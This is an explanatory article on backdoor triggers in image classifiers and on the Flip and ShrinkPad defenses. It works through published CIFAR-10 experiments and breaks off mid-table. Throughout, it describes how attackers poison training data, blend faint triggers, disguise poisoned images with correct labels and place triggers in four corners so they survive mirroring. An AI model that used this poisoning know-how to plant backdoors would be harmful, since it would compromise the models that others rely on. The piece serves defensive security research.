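# Flipping and padding inputs to stop backdoor triggers, and how triggers at several locations evade them

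## What are backdoor triggers, and where do input-perturbation defenses act?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose in advance. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In these models, the trigger is usually a small patch, a faint overlay or some other change to the pixels. One family of defenses alters each image before the model classifies it, without changing the model itself, for instance by mirroring the image or by shrinking it and padding the edges. These input-perturbation defenses work if the trigger no longer takes effect once its position or appearance differs from that in the training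 images.

Backdoors are a practical concern because few people control every step of building the neural networks they use. Training takes a lot of data and computing power, so people download datasets compiled by strangers, outsource training to a cloud provider, or use a model someone else trained. Each of these gives an outsider a chance to insert a backdoor.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard image dataset with 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and deer. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a classifier label any picture as a deer. The attacker takes some of the training images of other classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, paints a 3×3 black-and-white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes the label to "deer". The square covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels. The altered images go into the training set with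 the untouched ones, and training proceeds as usual.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, ran this attack with a quarter of the training images poisoned. Two common network designs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, then classified 91.9 and 94.1 percent of ordinary test images correctly. With the square added, both networks labelled 100 percent of test images from other classes "deer".

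Li and colleagues describe the stamping of an image with the formula

x_poisoned = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ x_trigger

Here x is the original image, and x_trigger holds the pattern. The mask α contains one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every colour channel, and ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, α is 1 under the square and 0 everywhere else, so the square replaces nine pixels. Values between 0 and 1 blend the pattern with the image. With α = 0.2, an image pixel of brightness 100 under a white trigger pixel of brightness 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

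Training then looks for the weights w that make the average error of the classifier C as small as possible over the benign and the poisoned images together:

min over w of E[ L(C(x; w), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D_poisoned ∪ D_benign

The loss L measures how badly the prediction for image x fits its label y. An honest trainer would minimise the same loss on different data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) splits the loss into a sum over benign images and a sum over poisoned images. The first sum is small when the network classifies benign images correctly. The second is small only when the network classifies stamped cats, ships and trucks as deer, and the square is the only feature those images reliably share. Weights that keep both sums low therefore produce an ordinary classifier with a built-in detector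 for the square.

Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = Pr[ C(S(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

where S(x) is the stamped version of a test image and y_target is the attacker's chosen class. The condition leaves out real deer, because a correct answer on those would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attacker needs it to stay high, since a visible drop would make the user suspicious, and a defender wants to bring the ASR down without losing it.

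A model can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images. If it classifies a stamped cat as a dog, the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong. A clean classifier with 92 percent accuracy, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would still classify about 0.9 percent of the other classes' images as "deer", so an ASR near 1 percent already means that the trigger has little or no effect left.

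### Patches, overlays and correctly labelled poison

The corner square is a version of the first attack of this kind, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested on handwritten digits and road signs in *BadNets*. The trigger for the digits was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom-right corner. When the attack made the network classify one chosen digit as another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tested the network on clean validation images would not have noticed the attack. Some filters in the network's first layer served only to detect the trigger. In the road-sign experiment, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the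 network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

A patch attack needs very little poisoned data. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 percent of the training set. Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of their training set, a far larger share, so the network had ample examples from which to learn the square.

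A patch is easy to see. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a less conspicuous attack, called Blended, which mixes a faint pattern k into the whole image x as α·k + (1 − α)·x, with the same α for every pixel. The pattern can be any picture, and Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. To attack a face-recognition system with a dataset of around 600,000 images, they added 115 images poisoned with the noise pattern at α = 0.2, which is hard to notice by eye. They raised α to 0.5 at test time, when the attacker may care less about being seen. The attack succeeded 97.43 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.82 percent, against 97.83 percent for a model without poison. They used a strict criterion, counting a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85.

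Li and colleagues later used the name "Blended" for a different kind of trigger in their experiments on flipping and padding. Their Blended Attack uses the same 3×3 corner square as their BadNets attack, made faint by setting α to 0.2 under the square and 0 elsewhere. Their Blended results therefore apply to a small, faint patch, not to a pattern that covers the whole picture.

Both attacks give the poisoned images wrong labels, which can expose them even if the trigger is invisible. Anyone who looks through the training set may come across a ship labelled "deer". Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on only 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its picture. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits.

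An attack that stamps the square only on pictures that really show deer mostly fails. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack passed 50 percent success for only one of the ten target classes. The network can recognise a deer by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the square.

Their label-consistent attack gets round this by making the deer hard to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative network, a model that produces realistic images, to shift the picture part of the way towards another class. The other changes the pixels slightly in whatever direction most confuses a separately trained classifier:

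x_adv = argmax of L(x′, y, θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the altered image x′ close enough to the original x that a person would still agree with the label. The parameters θ are those of a separate classifier, which the attacker uses because they have no access to the victim's training. With 75 such images, the pixel-based version succeeded more than 50 percent of the time for half of the target classes. Turner and colleagues also found that the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger present but stayed high to the end of training when the trigger was removed. This is good evidence that the network was relying on the pattern and had not learned to recognise the animals. They also refined the attack by putting the pattern in all four corners, so that it would survive the random flips and crops common in training.

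### What the attacker controls and what the user can still do

Chen and colleagues assume a weak attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team, who can add a few images to the training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Gu and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, an outside trainer who receives a description of a network from a user and returns trained weights. The user accepts the weights if the network is accurate enough on held-out images. The trainer may add poisoned data, change the training settings or even write the weights by hand.

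Guo and colleagues call these situations partial control and full control. Under partial control, someone else trains the model and may inspect the data, so the attacker has reason to label the poisoned images correctly. An attacker with full control trains the model and need not show anyone the poisoned images, so wrong labels are not a drawback. Full control also makes it easier to adapt to a defense, because the attacker can change the poisoned images at every training step instead of having to fix their form in advance.

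*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), sorts the cases by what the user takes from a third party. The table follows their scheme and splits finished models by whether the user gets the files or only an API (a service that accepts an image and returns an answer).

| What the user takes from outside | What the attacker can change | What the user can still change |
|---|---|---|
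| Dataset | Training data | Data, training, model and test inputs |
| Training platform | Data and training procedure | Trained model and test inputs |
| Finished model, as files | Data, training and model | Model and test inputs |
| Finished model, through an API | Data, training and model | Test inputs |

In every row, the user keeps control of the test inputs, so even a user who can do nothing else about a suspect model can alter an image before passing it to the model.

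### Mismatch, backdoor removal and trigger removal

The survey compares a backdoor attack to opening a door with a key. The attack works only if the model contains the backdoor, the image contains the trigger, and the two match. A defense can target any of these conditions.

Most methods in the survey try to remove the backdoor or prevent it from forming. Some filter suspicious images out of the training set. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then trains the network a little further. Neural Cleanse searches for a likely trigger for each class and uses the triggers it finds to clean the model. A smaller group of defenses screens test images to try to keep triggers away from the model. One of them overlays other pictures on a suspicious image and rejects the image if the predictions hardly vary, since a working trigger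 tends to force the same answer whatever else is in the picture.

Input perturbation changes every test image in the hope that any trigger in it will no longer match what the network learned. Li and colleagues' survey includes flipping and shrinking in this category, along with methods that rebuild the image with an auto-encoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) or redraw it in another style.

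The borders between these groups are blurry. Guo and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act on the input data, the model or the training set, and they describe processing every input as a way to remove any trigger it may contain. Flipping seems better described as "mismatch" than as removal, because a mirrored image still contains the whole square, reversed and in the bottom-left corner. Whether the defense works depends on how the network responds to the square in its new place.

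Transforming the input is practical for a user who has only an API. Such a user cannot prune or retrain the model without its weights, and has no access to the training data. Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse also need clean images, which the user may not have. The user can still screen images by overlaying other pictures on them, but this requires several predictions for each image. A flip takes little computation and requires only one prediction, with no clean data or knowledge of the trigger. For these reasons, Li and colleagues suggest that transforming the input would be the primary defense for people who use third-party APIs.

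The backdoor stays in the model, however, so the user has to transform every image for as long as the model is in use. Most of those images will be clean, and Guo and colleagues warn that processing inputs too heavily will reduce accuracy on them. The method also has no guarantee of working. It relies on the observation that triggers in existing attacks are sensitive to changes in position and appearance, and Li and colleagues caution in their survey that attackers who adapt can probably get past such empirical defenses.

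## Why can moving a trigger by a few pixels switch a backdoor off?

Before proposing any defense, Li and colleagues tested how a backdoored network responds when the trigger's location or appearance changes. They changed one at a time in the test images, leaving the other as it was during training.

### Location and appearance

The mask α sets how strongly the trigger replaces each pixel. The minimum covering box is the smallest rectangle that contains every non-zero entry of α. The trigger's location is the position of the box's bottom-right pixel. The trigger's appearance is the colour and arrangement of its pixels inside the box.

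For a 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner of a 32×32 image, the covering box is the square itself, and the location is row 32, column 32. Sliding the square two pixels to the left changes only its location, to row 32, column 30. Repainting its pixels changes only its appearance. Mirroring the image changes both, because it reverses the pattern and puts the square at row 32, column 3. Shrinking the image also changes both, because it moves the square and mixes neighbouring pixels.

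The definition suits a single compact patch. The covering box of Turner and colleagues' four-corner pattern is the whole image, so the pattern's location is the image's bottom-right pixel, which gives no information about where the other three pieces are.

### Moving and recolouring the square

Li and colleagues again trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the images poisoned. The trigger was the 3×3 corner square from the worked example, with gray pixels (value 128) in place of the white ones. Training included random cropping, a standard technique that pads each image by 4 pixels and cuts out a random 32×32 window, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in any direction. They cropped the images before stamping the square on them, so the animals and vehicles moved during training while the square always covered the same nine pixels.

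They then stamped the square at other positions on the test images and measured the ASR. It was 100 percent in the original position but fell below 50 percent when the square was only 2 or 3 pixels away, less than a tenth of the image's width. A square moved 2 pixels sideways still covers three of its original nine pixels, and one moved 3 pixels covers none. An ASR just under 50 percent would still be useful to an attacker, so a shift this small weakens the backdoor but may not disable it. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), a later short paper from the same group, repeats this result and is not an independent replication.

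To test the effect of the trigger's appearance, Li and colleagues kept the square in its corner and replaced the gray value of 128 with other values from 0 to 255. Darker values made the ASR drop sharply, while brighter values had no effect. Failure at 0 is expected, because the whole square is then black and has no pattern. The results suggest that the network had learned to detect contrast between the black pixels and the lighter ones, and that more contrast than in training did not weaken the attack. Li and colleagues conclude only that the attack is sensitive to appearance, and consider the exact relationship hard to describe because a trigger's appearance can change in so many ways.

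Some changes in appearance made almost no difference to the ASR. In another experiment, on ResNet-34 with a black-and-white square as the trigger, adding random noise to the whole image with a standard deviation of 20, on the 0 to 255 scale, reduced clean accuracy to 36.4 percent but left the ASR at 100 percent. Random brightness changes of up to 40 percent also left it at 100 percent. A white pixel that loses 40 percent of its brightness still has a value of 153, far above the black pixels next to it, which fits the explanation based on contrast. Location looks easier to exploit than appearance, and Li and colleagues recommend spatial transformations for this reason.

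*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2019) provides independent evidence that location matters. The team pasted a picture of a butterfly into the bottom-left corner of 150 CIFAR-10 training images of deer, labelled them "horse", and trained a ResNet-18. They then tested the network on four groups of 1,000 deer images, with the butterfly in a different place in each group.

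| Position of the butterfly in the test images | Share classified as "horse" |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random position in each image | 4.1% |

Moving the trigger by a single pixel halved the attack's success in one direction and cut it by more than 80 percent in the other. Deer and horses look alike, so the 4.1 percent may include some mistakes that the butterfly didn't cause. The drop is steeper than in Li and colleagues' experiment, but Xiang and colleagues used a different trigger and network, and poisoned only 0.3 percent of the training set.

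### How a network can tie a trigger to a place

These results are odd at first sight, because the main operation in an image classifier treats every position alike. A convolutional layer slides a small filter f across the image x and computes, at each position,

F[i, j] = Σ over a, b of f[a, b] · x[i + a, j + b]

The filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so if a pattern moves 3 pixels to the left, the filter's response moves with it and keeps its strength. A filter that detects the square in one corner should therefore detect it just as well in the middle of the image. The grid of a filter's responses is called a feature map, and a layer with many filters produces many of these maps, called channels.

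The end of the network can undo this. Many classifiers flatten the last feature maps into one long list and pass it to a fully connected layer, which gives every entry its own weight:

score = Σ over c, i, j of w_c[i, j] · F_c[i, j]

If the trigger appears only in the bottom-right corner of the training images, training can raise the score for the target class, "deer", by adjusting the weights for that corner. When the trigger moves, the network's response to it is multiplied by other weights, which training never adjusted for the trigger.

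Global average pooling replaces the flattened list with one average per channel:

score = Σ over c of w_c · (average of F_c[i, j] over all i, j)

With global average pooling, each channel has a single weight, so the position of a response in the feature map makes no difference at this stage. If only flattening tied a trigger to its place, a network with this pooling would respond to the trigger anywhere.

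Position can also affect the network's response earlier, at the borders of the image. Convolutional layers usually surround the image with zeros so that the filter can be centred on the outermost pixels. A 3×3 filter can overlap a 3×3 square from 16 positions when the square is in a corner, and from 25 when it is at least one pixel from every edge. Moving the square away from the corner also replaces the zeros beside it with ordinary image pixels. The next layer therefore receives a different pattern of responses, even though the square is unchanged.

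*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that a network can use image borders to tell where a patch is. A network with one convolutional layer, followed by global max pooling (which keeps only the largest response in each channel), perfectly classified images by the patch's location. This was possible because a filter's strongest response can fall inside the image for one patch location and outside it for another. In deeper networks, border effects can reach positions far from the edge.

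Downsampling is another source of position information. Networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps, often by keeping the largest value in each pair of neighbours along each axis. For example, the row of responses 0 0 9 9 0 0 splits into the pairs (0, 0), (9, 9) and (0, 0), so the output is 0 9 0. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, the pairs become (0, 0), (0, 9) and (9, 0), and the output is 0 9 9. The shift widens the response from one value to two, which can change how later layers respond. This could help explain why a single pixel mattered so much in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, although they did not test this explanation.

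Borders and downsampling seem especially relevant to VGG-19. The standard network halves the width of its feature maps five times, which reduces a 32-pixel image to a single cell. Flattening one cell cannot preserve position, so it does not explain why the network was still sensitive to shifts of 2 or 3 pixels.

### Testing the explanation with global average pooling

In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) tested whether global average pooling lets a trigger work in positions not used in training. They built pairs of nearly identical networks. One network in each pair had global average pooling near the end, and the other had a flatten layer instead, in some cases followed by a fully connected layer. They trained each network with the trigger in one position, tested it with the trigger in others, and repeated every experiment ten times.

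In sound recognition, the results for a large network matched the prediction. The trigger was a short tone at the beginning, middle or end of a recording. Without pooling, the attack worked only when the tone was in the same place in training and testing, but with pooling it worked in every position. Koffas's (2021) master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, contains earlier versions of these experiments and gives figures for a smaller network. When the tone was at the end of the recordings in training and in the middle in testing, the attack succeeded 8.49 percent of the time without pooling and 60.54 percent with it.

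The results for text classifiers were more complicated. The trigger was a phrase of five unrelated words in a film review. In two of the three network designs, pooling made the phrase about equally effective wherever it appeared, but it also made the backdoor harder to plant. In the later paper, the attack's success rate never passed 65 percent unless the network overfitted its training data. In one of the thesis's designs without pooling, the phrase triggered the backdoor more than 97 percent of the time when it was at the start of a test review, even if it had been in the middle or at the end during training. The attack performed poorly when the phrase was elsewhere in the test review.

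The image results did not fit the prediction well. Koffas and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images. The trigger was an 8×8 square of random pixels in the upper-left corner, the lower-right corner or the middle. With or without pooling, the attack success rate reached 90 percent only when the trigger was in the same position in training and testing. Pooling helped in three of the mismatched cases, but only to about 33 percent, and poisoning many more images did not raise this much.

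The thesis covers two more image networks, including ResNet-18, which has global average pooling by default. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the square was in a corner during training but in the middle during testing.

| Network | Corner used in training | With flatten layer | With global average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network from the later paper | Upper left | 0.34% | 46% |
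| Small network from the later paper | Lower right | 0.77% | 48% |
| Second small network | Upper left | 0.7% | 59% |
| Second small network | Lower right | 1.21% | 27% |
| ResNet-18 | Upper left | 3% | 25% |
| ResNet-18 | Lower right | 9% | 37% |

Pooling raised the success rate in every row, so flattening ties triggers to particular locations. But flattening cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the attacks with pooling still failed more than half the time. Koffas also found no general benefit for other changes of position. The individual figures are rough because they are averages of three runs, and the first network did better here than in the later ten-run experiment. The ResNet-18 comparison is also harder to interpret than the others, because replacing the network's pooling layer lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

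Koffas and colleagues suggest that pooling has little effect in deep image networks because the earlier layers have already discarded the spatial information. But if that were so, the trigger should have worked in any position, with or without pooling, and in their results it did not. It seems more likely that the information remained in a form that pooling could not remove.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows through experiments with standard networks such as ResNet-18 that position can survive global average pooling, because different channels carry information about different places. Suppose that one channel responds to a square beside the bottom-right border and another responds to a square with image pixels all around it. Averaging removes the position of each response within its channel, but the two averages still show whether the square was beside that border. When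 the experimenters shuffled the channels, the network lost much of its ability to identify position, but its object recognition suffered much less.

This may explain why ResNet-34 was still sensitive to location in Li and colleagues' experiment, even though it pools globally. Global pooling discards position, but by then the borders and the downsampling may already have produced channels that respond to the trigger only in its original corner. Nobody in these studies examined the channels of a backdoored ResNet-34, so this explanation is an inference.

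Whether a backdoor still works when its trigger moves depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Xiang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with the same butterfly, two classes and number of poisoned images, but varied the butterfly's position from one training image to the next. When they placed the butterfly at random positions in the test images, the attack succeeded 98.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent when the butterfly had stayed in one corner during training. The network could therefore learn to recognise the butterfly almost anywhere if its position varied in the training images.

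If the trigger is in the same place in every poisoned image, the training loss doesn't favour a detector that works everywhere, because a detector for "this square in this corner" fits those images as well as one for "this square anywhere". The corner detector may even have an advantage, because a benign image is less likely to contain a similar pattern in exactly that corner and set it off.

*SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of trigger characteristics, found that the attack success rate (ASR) can vary with the trigger's position even when the trigger stays in the same place for training and testing. No position was best for every dataset and model. The variation with position is further evidence that networks sometimes use absolute location, but it does not help a defender predict where an attacker will put the trigger.

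### The single-location assumption

Flipping and padding rely on the assumption that a backdoor responds to its trigger only within a few pixels of where the trigger was during training. These experiments make that assumption plausible. If it holds, a defender does not need to find the trigger, because moving the whole image moves the trigger too, wherever it is.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 have shown that backdoors triggered by fixed patches are sensitive to the patch's location. Li and colleagues found this with one small square on two networks, Xiang and colleagues with a butterfly on a third, and Koffas and colleagues with larger squares. The figure of 2 to 3 pixels comes only from Li and colleagues' square. It does not establish a general threshold, since a one-pixel shift was enough to weaken the butterfly attack.

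Extending the assumption to larger images is a guess. Three pixels are about 9 percent of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 1 percent of the width of a 224-pixel image. The experiments do not show whether a network's tolerance for shifts stays at a few pixels or grows with image and trigger size. They also used only compact patches, so they do not show how shifting a faint pattern spread over the whole image would affect the backdoor.

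The assumption also depends on what the attacker does. Most attacks used static triggers when Li and colleagues wrote, but Xiang and colleagues had already argued that fixing the trigger's position was a poor choice because it makes the poisoned images easier to find and the attack easier to break.

The shift experiments moved only the trigger. A flip or a shrink-and-pad changes the whole image, including the object the network is supposed to recognise, and padding also adds black borders around it. Li and colleagues therefore had to test separately whether these transformations would stop the trigger and still leave the image recognisable.

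## How do flipping and shrink-and-pad work, and how well did they do when proposed?

Li and colleagues proposed a defense that changes the whole test image, so that any trigger in it changes too. The user applies a transformation T to the image x and uses the model's prediction C(T(x)) instead of C(x).

The transformed image must still be a valid input to the model. Li and colleagues call a transformation shape-preserving if its output always has the same width, height, number of colour channels and range of pixel values as its input. They concentrated on two such transformations. Flip mirrors the image left to right, and ShrinkPad shrinks the image and surrounds it with black pixels.

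### Flip

Flip moves every pixel to the mirrored column of the same row. For an image W pixels wide, with columns numbered from 0, the rule is

Flip(x)[c, i, j] = x[c, i, W − 1 − j]

where c is the colour channel, i the row and j the column. In a 32-pixel row, the pixel in column 31 goes to column 0, the one in column 30 goes to column 1, and so on. A 3×3 patch in the bottom-right corner covers columns 29 to 31 before the flip and columns 0 to 2 after it. The pattern is also reversed, so a row of the patch that ran white, white, black now runs black, white, white.

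The patch has moved 29 pixels, about ten times the distance that cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 50 percent in the shift experiment. But a corner is the best case for the defender. If the left edge of a 3-pixel-wide patch is in column s, flipping moves that edge to column 29 − s, a distance of |29 − 2s| pixels. With s = 14, in the middle of the image, the patch moves one pixel. Flip would then work only if reversing the pattern disabled the trigger, and a symmetrical pattern would hardly change.

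Flip has no settings or randomness, so an attacker who expects it knows exactly where the trigger will land.

### ShrinkPad

ShrinkPad-k has one setting, the number of pixels k to take off each side length. For a square image of width W, it works as follows:

1. Shrink the image to W − k by W − k pixels by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the old image.
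2. Pick a vertical offset a and a horizontal offset b at random from the whole numbers 0 to k.
3. Start with a black image of the original size and paste the small image into it, a rows from the top and b columns from the left.

Li and colleagues describe the padding only as random, so equal chances for all offsets are an assumption in what follows.

ShrinkPad-4 shrinks a 32×32 image to 28×28. Each offset has five possible values, so there are 25 placements. The 3-pixel patch becomes 3 × 28/32 ≈ 2.6 pixels wide. When a = b = 4, the small image lies against the bottom and right edges and the patch is still in its corner. In the other 24 placements, the patch moves up, left or both, by as much as 4 pixels each way. In 16 of the 25, it moves at least 3 pixels in at least one direction.

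Other parts of the image move by different amounts. A point p pixels from the left edge ends up at p × (W − k)/W + b, so its shift is b − kp/W. With ShrinkPad-4, the right edge moves 0 to 4 pixels left, and the left edge moves 0 to 4 pixels right. The centre moves at most 2 pixels horizontally and 2 vertically. A trigger in the middle of the image is therefore the hardest for ShrinkPad to move, as it is for Flip.

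Shrinking also changes the patch. Suppose one row of the patch has the values 255, 0, 255 (white, black, white) and the picture beside it has brightness 100. Plain bilinear interpolation along that row gives roughly 200, 55, 237. The pattern is still there, but its contrast is lower and some of the neighbouring picture is mixed in. The same averaging happens between rows.

Random resizing and padding had already been used to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has perturbed slightly to fool a correctly trained network. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized 299-pixel images to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded them to 331, which gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. When the attacker did not know about the defense, the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard network, rose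 from 0 to 96.9 percent under one strong attack. Xie and colleagues argued that resizing and padding break up the fine structure of the perturbations, and that an attacker cannot prepare for a transformation that the defender picks at random.

That argument is weaker for backdoors. An attacker who makes adversarial examples can change only the image, but a backdoor attacker also influences training and can prepare the model for many versions of the trigger. ShrinkPad-4 has only 25 placements to prepare for. The defense depends on the model having learned the trigger in one location, and Flip can work under that condition without any randomness.

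### Transformation robustness

To measure how well an attack survives a transformation, Li and colleagues define its transformation robustness as the ASR after the user has transformed the triggered images:

R_T(S) = ASR(T(S)) = Pr[ C(T(S(x))) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

S stamps the trigger on the image, T transforms the stamped image, and C classifies the result. R_T ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the transformation did nothing to stop the attack. A defender wants R_T close to the small share of images that the model would mistakenly put in the target class even without a trigger.

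If T involves chance, R_T averages over the possible outcomes. For ShrinkPad-4 with equally likely offsets,

R_T = (1/25) × Σ over a, b of R(a, b)

where R(a, b) is the ASR for one fixed placement. A trigger that worked perfectly in its own corner and nowhere else would succeed in one placement out of 25, which gives an R_T of 4 percent plus a little for ordinary mistakes.

Like any ASR, R_T does not show whether the model gets the right answer once the trigger has failed.

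### Results for BadNets and Blended

The original tests, from 2020 and 2021, used CIFAR-10's small images. Li and colleagues attacked VGG-19 and ResNet-34 with static triggers and "deer" as the target class. BadNets used the black-and-white corner square, and Blended used the faint version of it, for which they poisoned 20 percent of the training images. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in percent.

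| Defense | VGG-19, BadNets | VGG-19, Blended | ResNet-34, BadNets | ResNet-34, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 / 100 | 91.5 / 100 | 94.1 / 100 | 93.1 / 100 |
| Flip | 91.0 / 1.1 | 91.1 / 0.9 | 93.6 / 0.8 | 92.8 / 0.8 |
| ShrinkPad-1 | 88.1 / 91.8 | 88.0 / 94.8 | 90.9 / 58.1 | 90.4 / 50.0 |
| ShrinkPad-2 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 88.6 / 40.8 | 92.1 / 14.9 | 90.9 / 18.2 |
| ShrinkPad-3 | 88.7 / 2.6 | 88.2 / 10.1 | 90.7 / 6.5 | 90.7 / 6.5 |
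| ShrinkPad-4 | 87.6 / 1.6 | 88.3 / 1.8 | 91.4 / 1.5 | 90.6 / 1.8 |

Flip reduced the ASR from 100 percent to about 1 percent in all four cases, roughly the rate that ordinary mistakes would produce, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It did not stop Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, whose four-corner trigger looks the same when mirrored.

ShrinkPad needed a larger shrink to do as well as flipping. ShrinkPad-1 moves a corner patch by at most one pixel, and on VGG-19 both attacks still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Their success rates fell steeply as k rose to 2 and 3, which agrees with the shift experiment. On ResNet-34, ShrinkPad-1 roughly halved the success rates of both attacks.

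Moving the trigger may not fully explain ShrinkPad's success. If all 25 offsets were equally likely and the trigger still worked in its original corner, ShrinkPad-4 would have had an ASR of at least 4 percent, but the measured values were between 1.5 and 1.8 percent. Either the shrunken square often failed even in that corner because interpolation had altered its pattern, or the program picked that corner less than one time in 25. The VGG-19 results for BadNets also suggest that movement was not the only cause. ShrinkPad-2 leaves the square within one pixel of its original place in four of nine placements. If the square had worked as well in those placements as it did under ShrinkPad-1, the ASR would have been about 41 percent, but it was 22.7 percent. Li and colleagues did not measure the effects of shrinking and moving separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

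On VGG-19, ShrinkPad-1 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 to 3.8 points, and ShrinkPad-4 lowered it by 3.2 to 4.3. Most of the loss came with the first pixel, so a defender who had decided to use ShrinkPad had little reason to choose a small k. On ResNet-34, ShrinkPad-4 lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

Li and colleagues attribute these modest losses to training, during which the networks had seen ordinary images after similar transformations. Random cropping, for example, had produced images with black borders and displaced objects. Cropping does not shrink or blur the objects, though, which may be why ShrinkPad caused a larger loss than Flip. The loss from Flip also depends on the subject, because mirroring turns a left-turn sign into a right-turn sign but leaves a frog recognizable as a frog.

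A saliency map marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. Without a defense, the maps for triggered images marked mainly the trigger, and the outline of the animal or vehicle hardly showed. After ShrinkPad-4, the maps for the same attacks marked the object's structure instead. This suggests that the networks had gone back to using the object, though the maps do not show that the labels were right. Li and colleagues do not report how many triggered images the networks classified correctly after Flip or ShrinkPad.

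### Comparison with slower defenses

Li and colleagues tested three established defenses against the same attacks. Two of them, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, repair the model. The third, an auto-encoder, rebuilds each test image before the model classifies it.

Fine-pruning normally includes a little more training after pruning, but they found that even one pass through the data could bring the backdoor back, so they only pruned. They pruned the last convolutional part of each network and chose how much to remove by trying different amounts on half of the test set. For Neural Cleanse, they used its developers' code and settings. They trained the auto-encoder for 100 passes through the data.

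The next table gives the range over the four combinations of network and attack, and the preparation time on a single GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. The times are averages that also include the label-consistent attack.

| Defense | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Remaining ASR | Preparation, VGG-19 | Preparation, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.3–0.9 | 0.8–1.1% | none | none |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 2.5–4.3 | 1.5–1.8% | none | none |
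| Fine-pruning | 0.6–7.9 | 0–0.7% | about 400 s | about 600 s |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.9–8.6 | 0.4–0.7% | about 30,000 s | about 80,000 s |
| Auto-encoder | 5.5–6.6 | 1.7–2.7% | about 2,000 s | about 2,000 s |

All five defenses stopped these attacks almost completely. The differences in ASR are too small to rank them, but clean accuracy separates them better. Flip lost the least clean accuracy in every combination except BadNets on VGG-19, where it lost 0.9 points and fine-pruning lost 0.6. The two model-repair methods were erratic. On VGG-19, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 7.9 points with the Blended attack, and Neural Cleanse lowered it by 8.6 points with BadNets. ShrinkPad-4 kept accuracy higher than the auto-encoder in all four cases. Gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little, because each case has only one result and no range over repeated runs.

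Flip and ShrinkPad needed no preparation, whereas Neural Cleanse took more than eight hours to prepare on VGG-19 and about 22 hours on ResNet-34. However, Flip and ShrinkPad take some time on every image. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which compares ShrinkPad with a newer defense, reports that ShrinkPad takes about 3 to 5 milliseconds per image. At 4 milliseconds, 100,000 images would take 400 seconds, as long as pruning VGG-19 once. This comparison is rough because the two timings come from different set-ups, but it shows why the advantage is greatest for a user with few images or no way to repair the model.

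The methods also differ in what they require. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox of many attacks and defenses, lists black-box access to the model as ShrinkPad's only requirement. The auto-encoder also needs images to train on.

### Noise and colour changes

A user could also try to disrupt the trigger by changing its appearance without moving it. Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34 by adding random noise and, separately, by changing the colours.

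The noise test added a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, to each pixel value. The standard deviation is on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The cells again give clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

| Standard deviation of the noise | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
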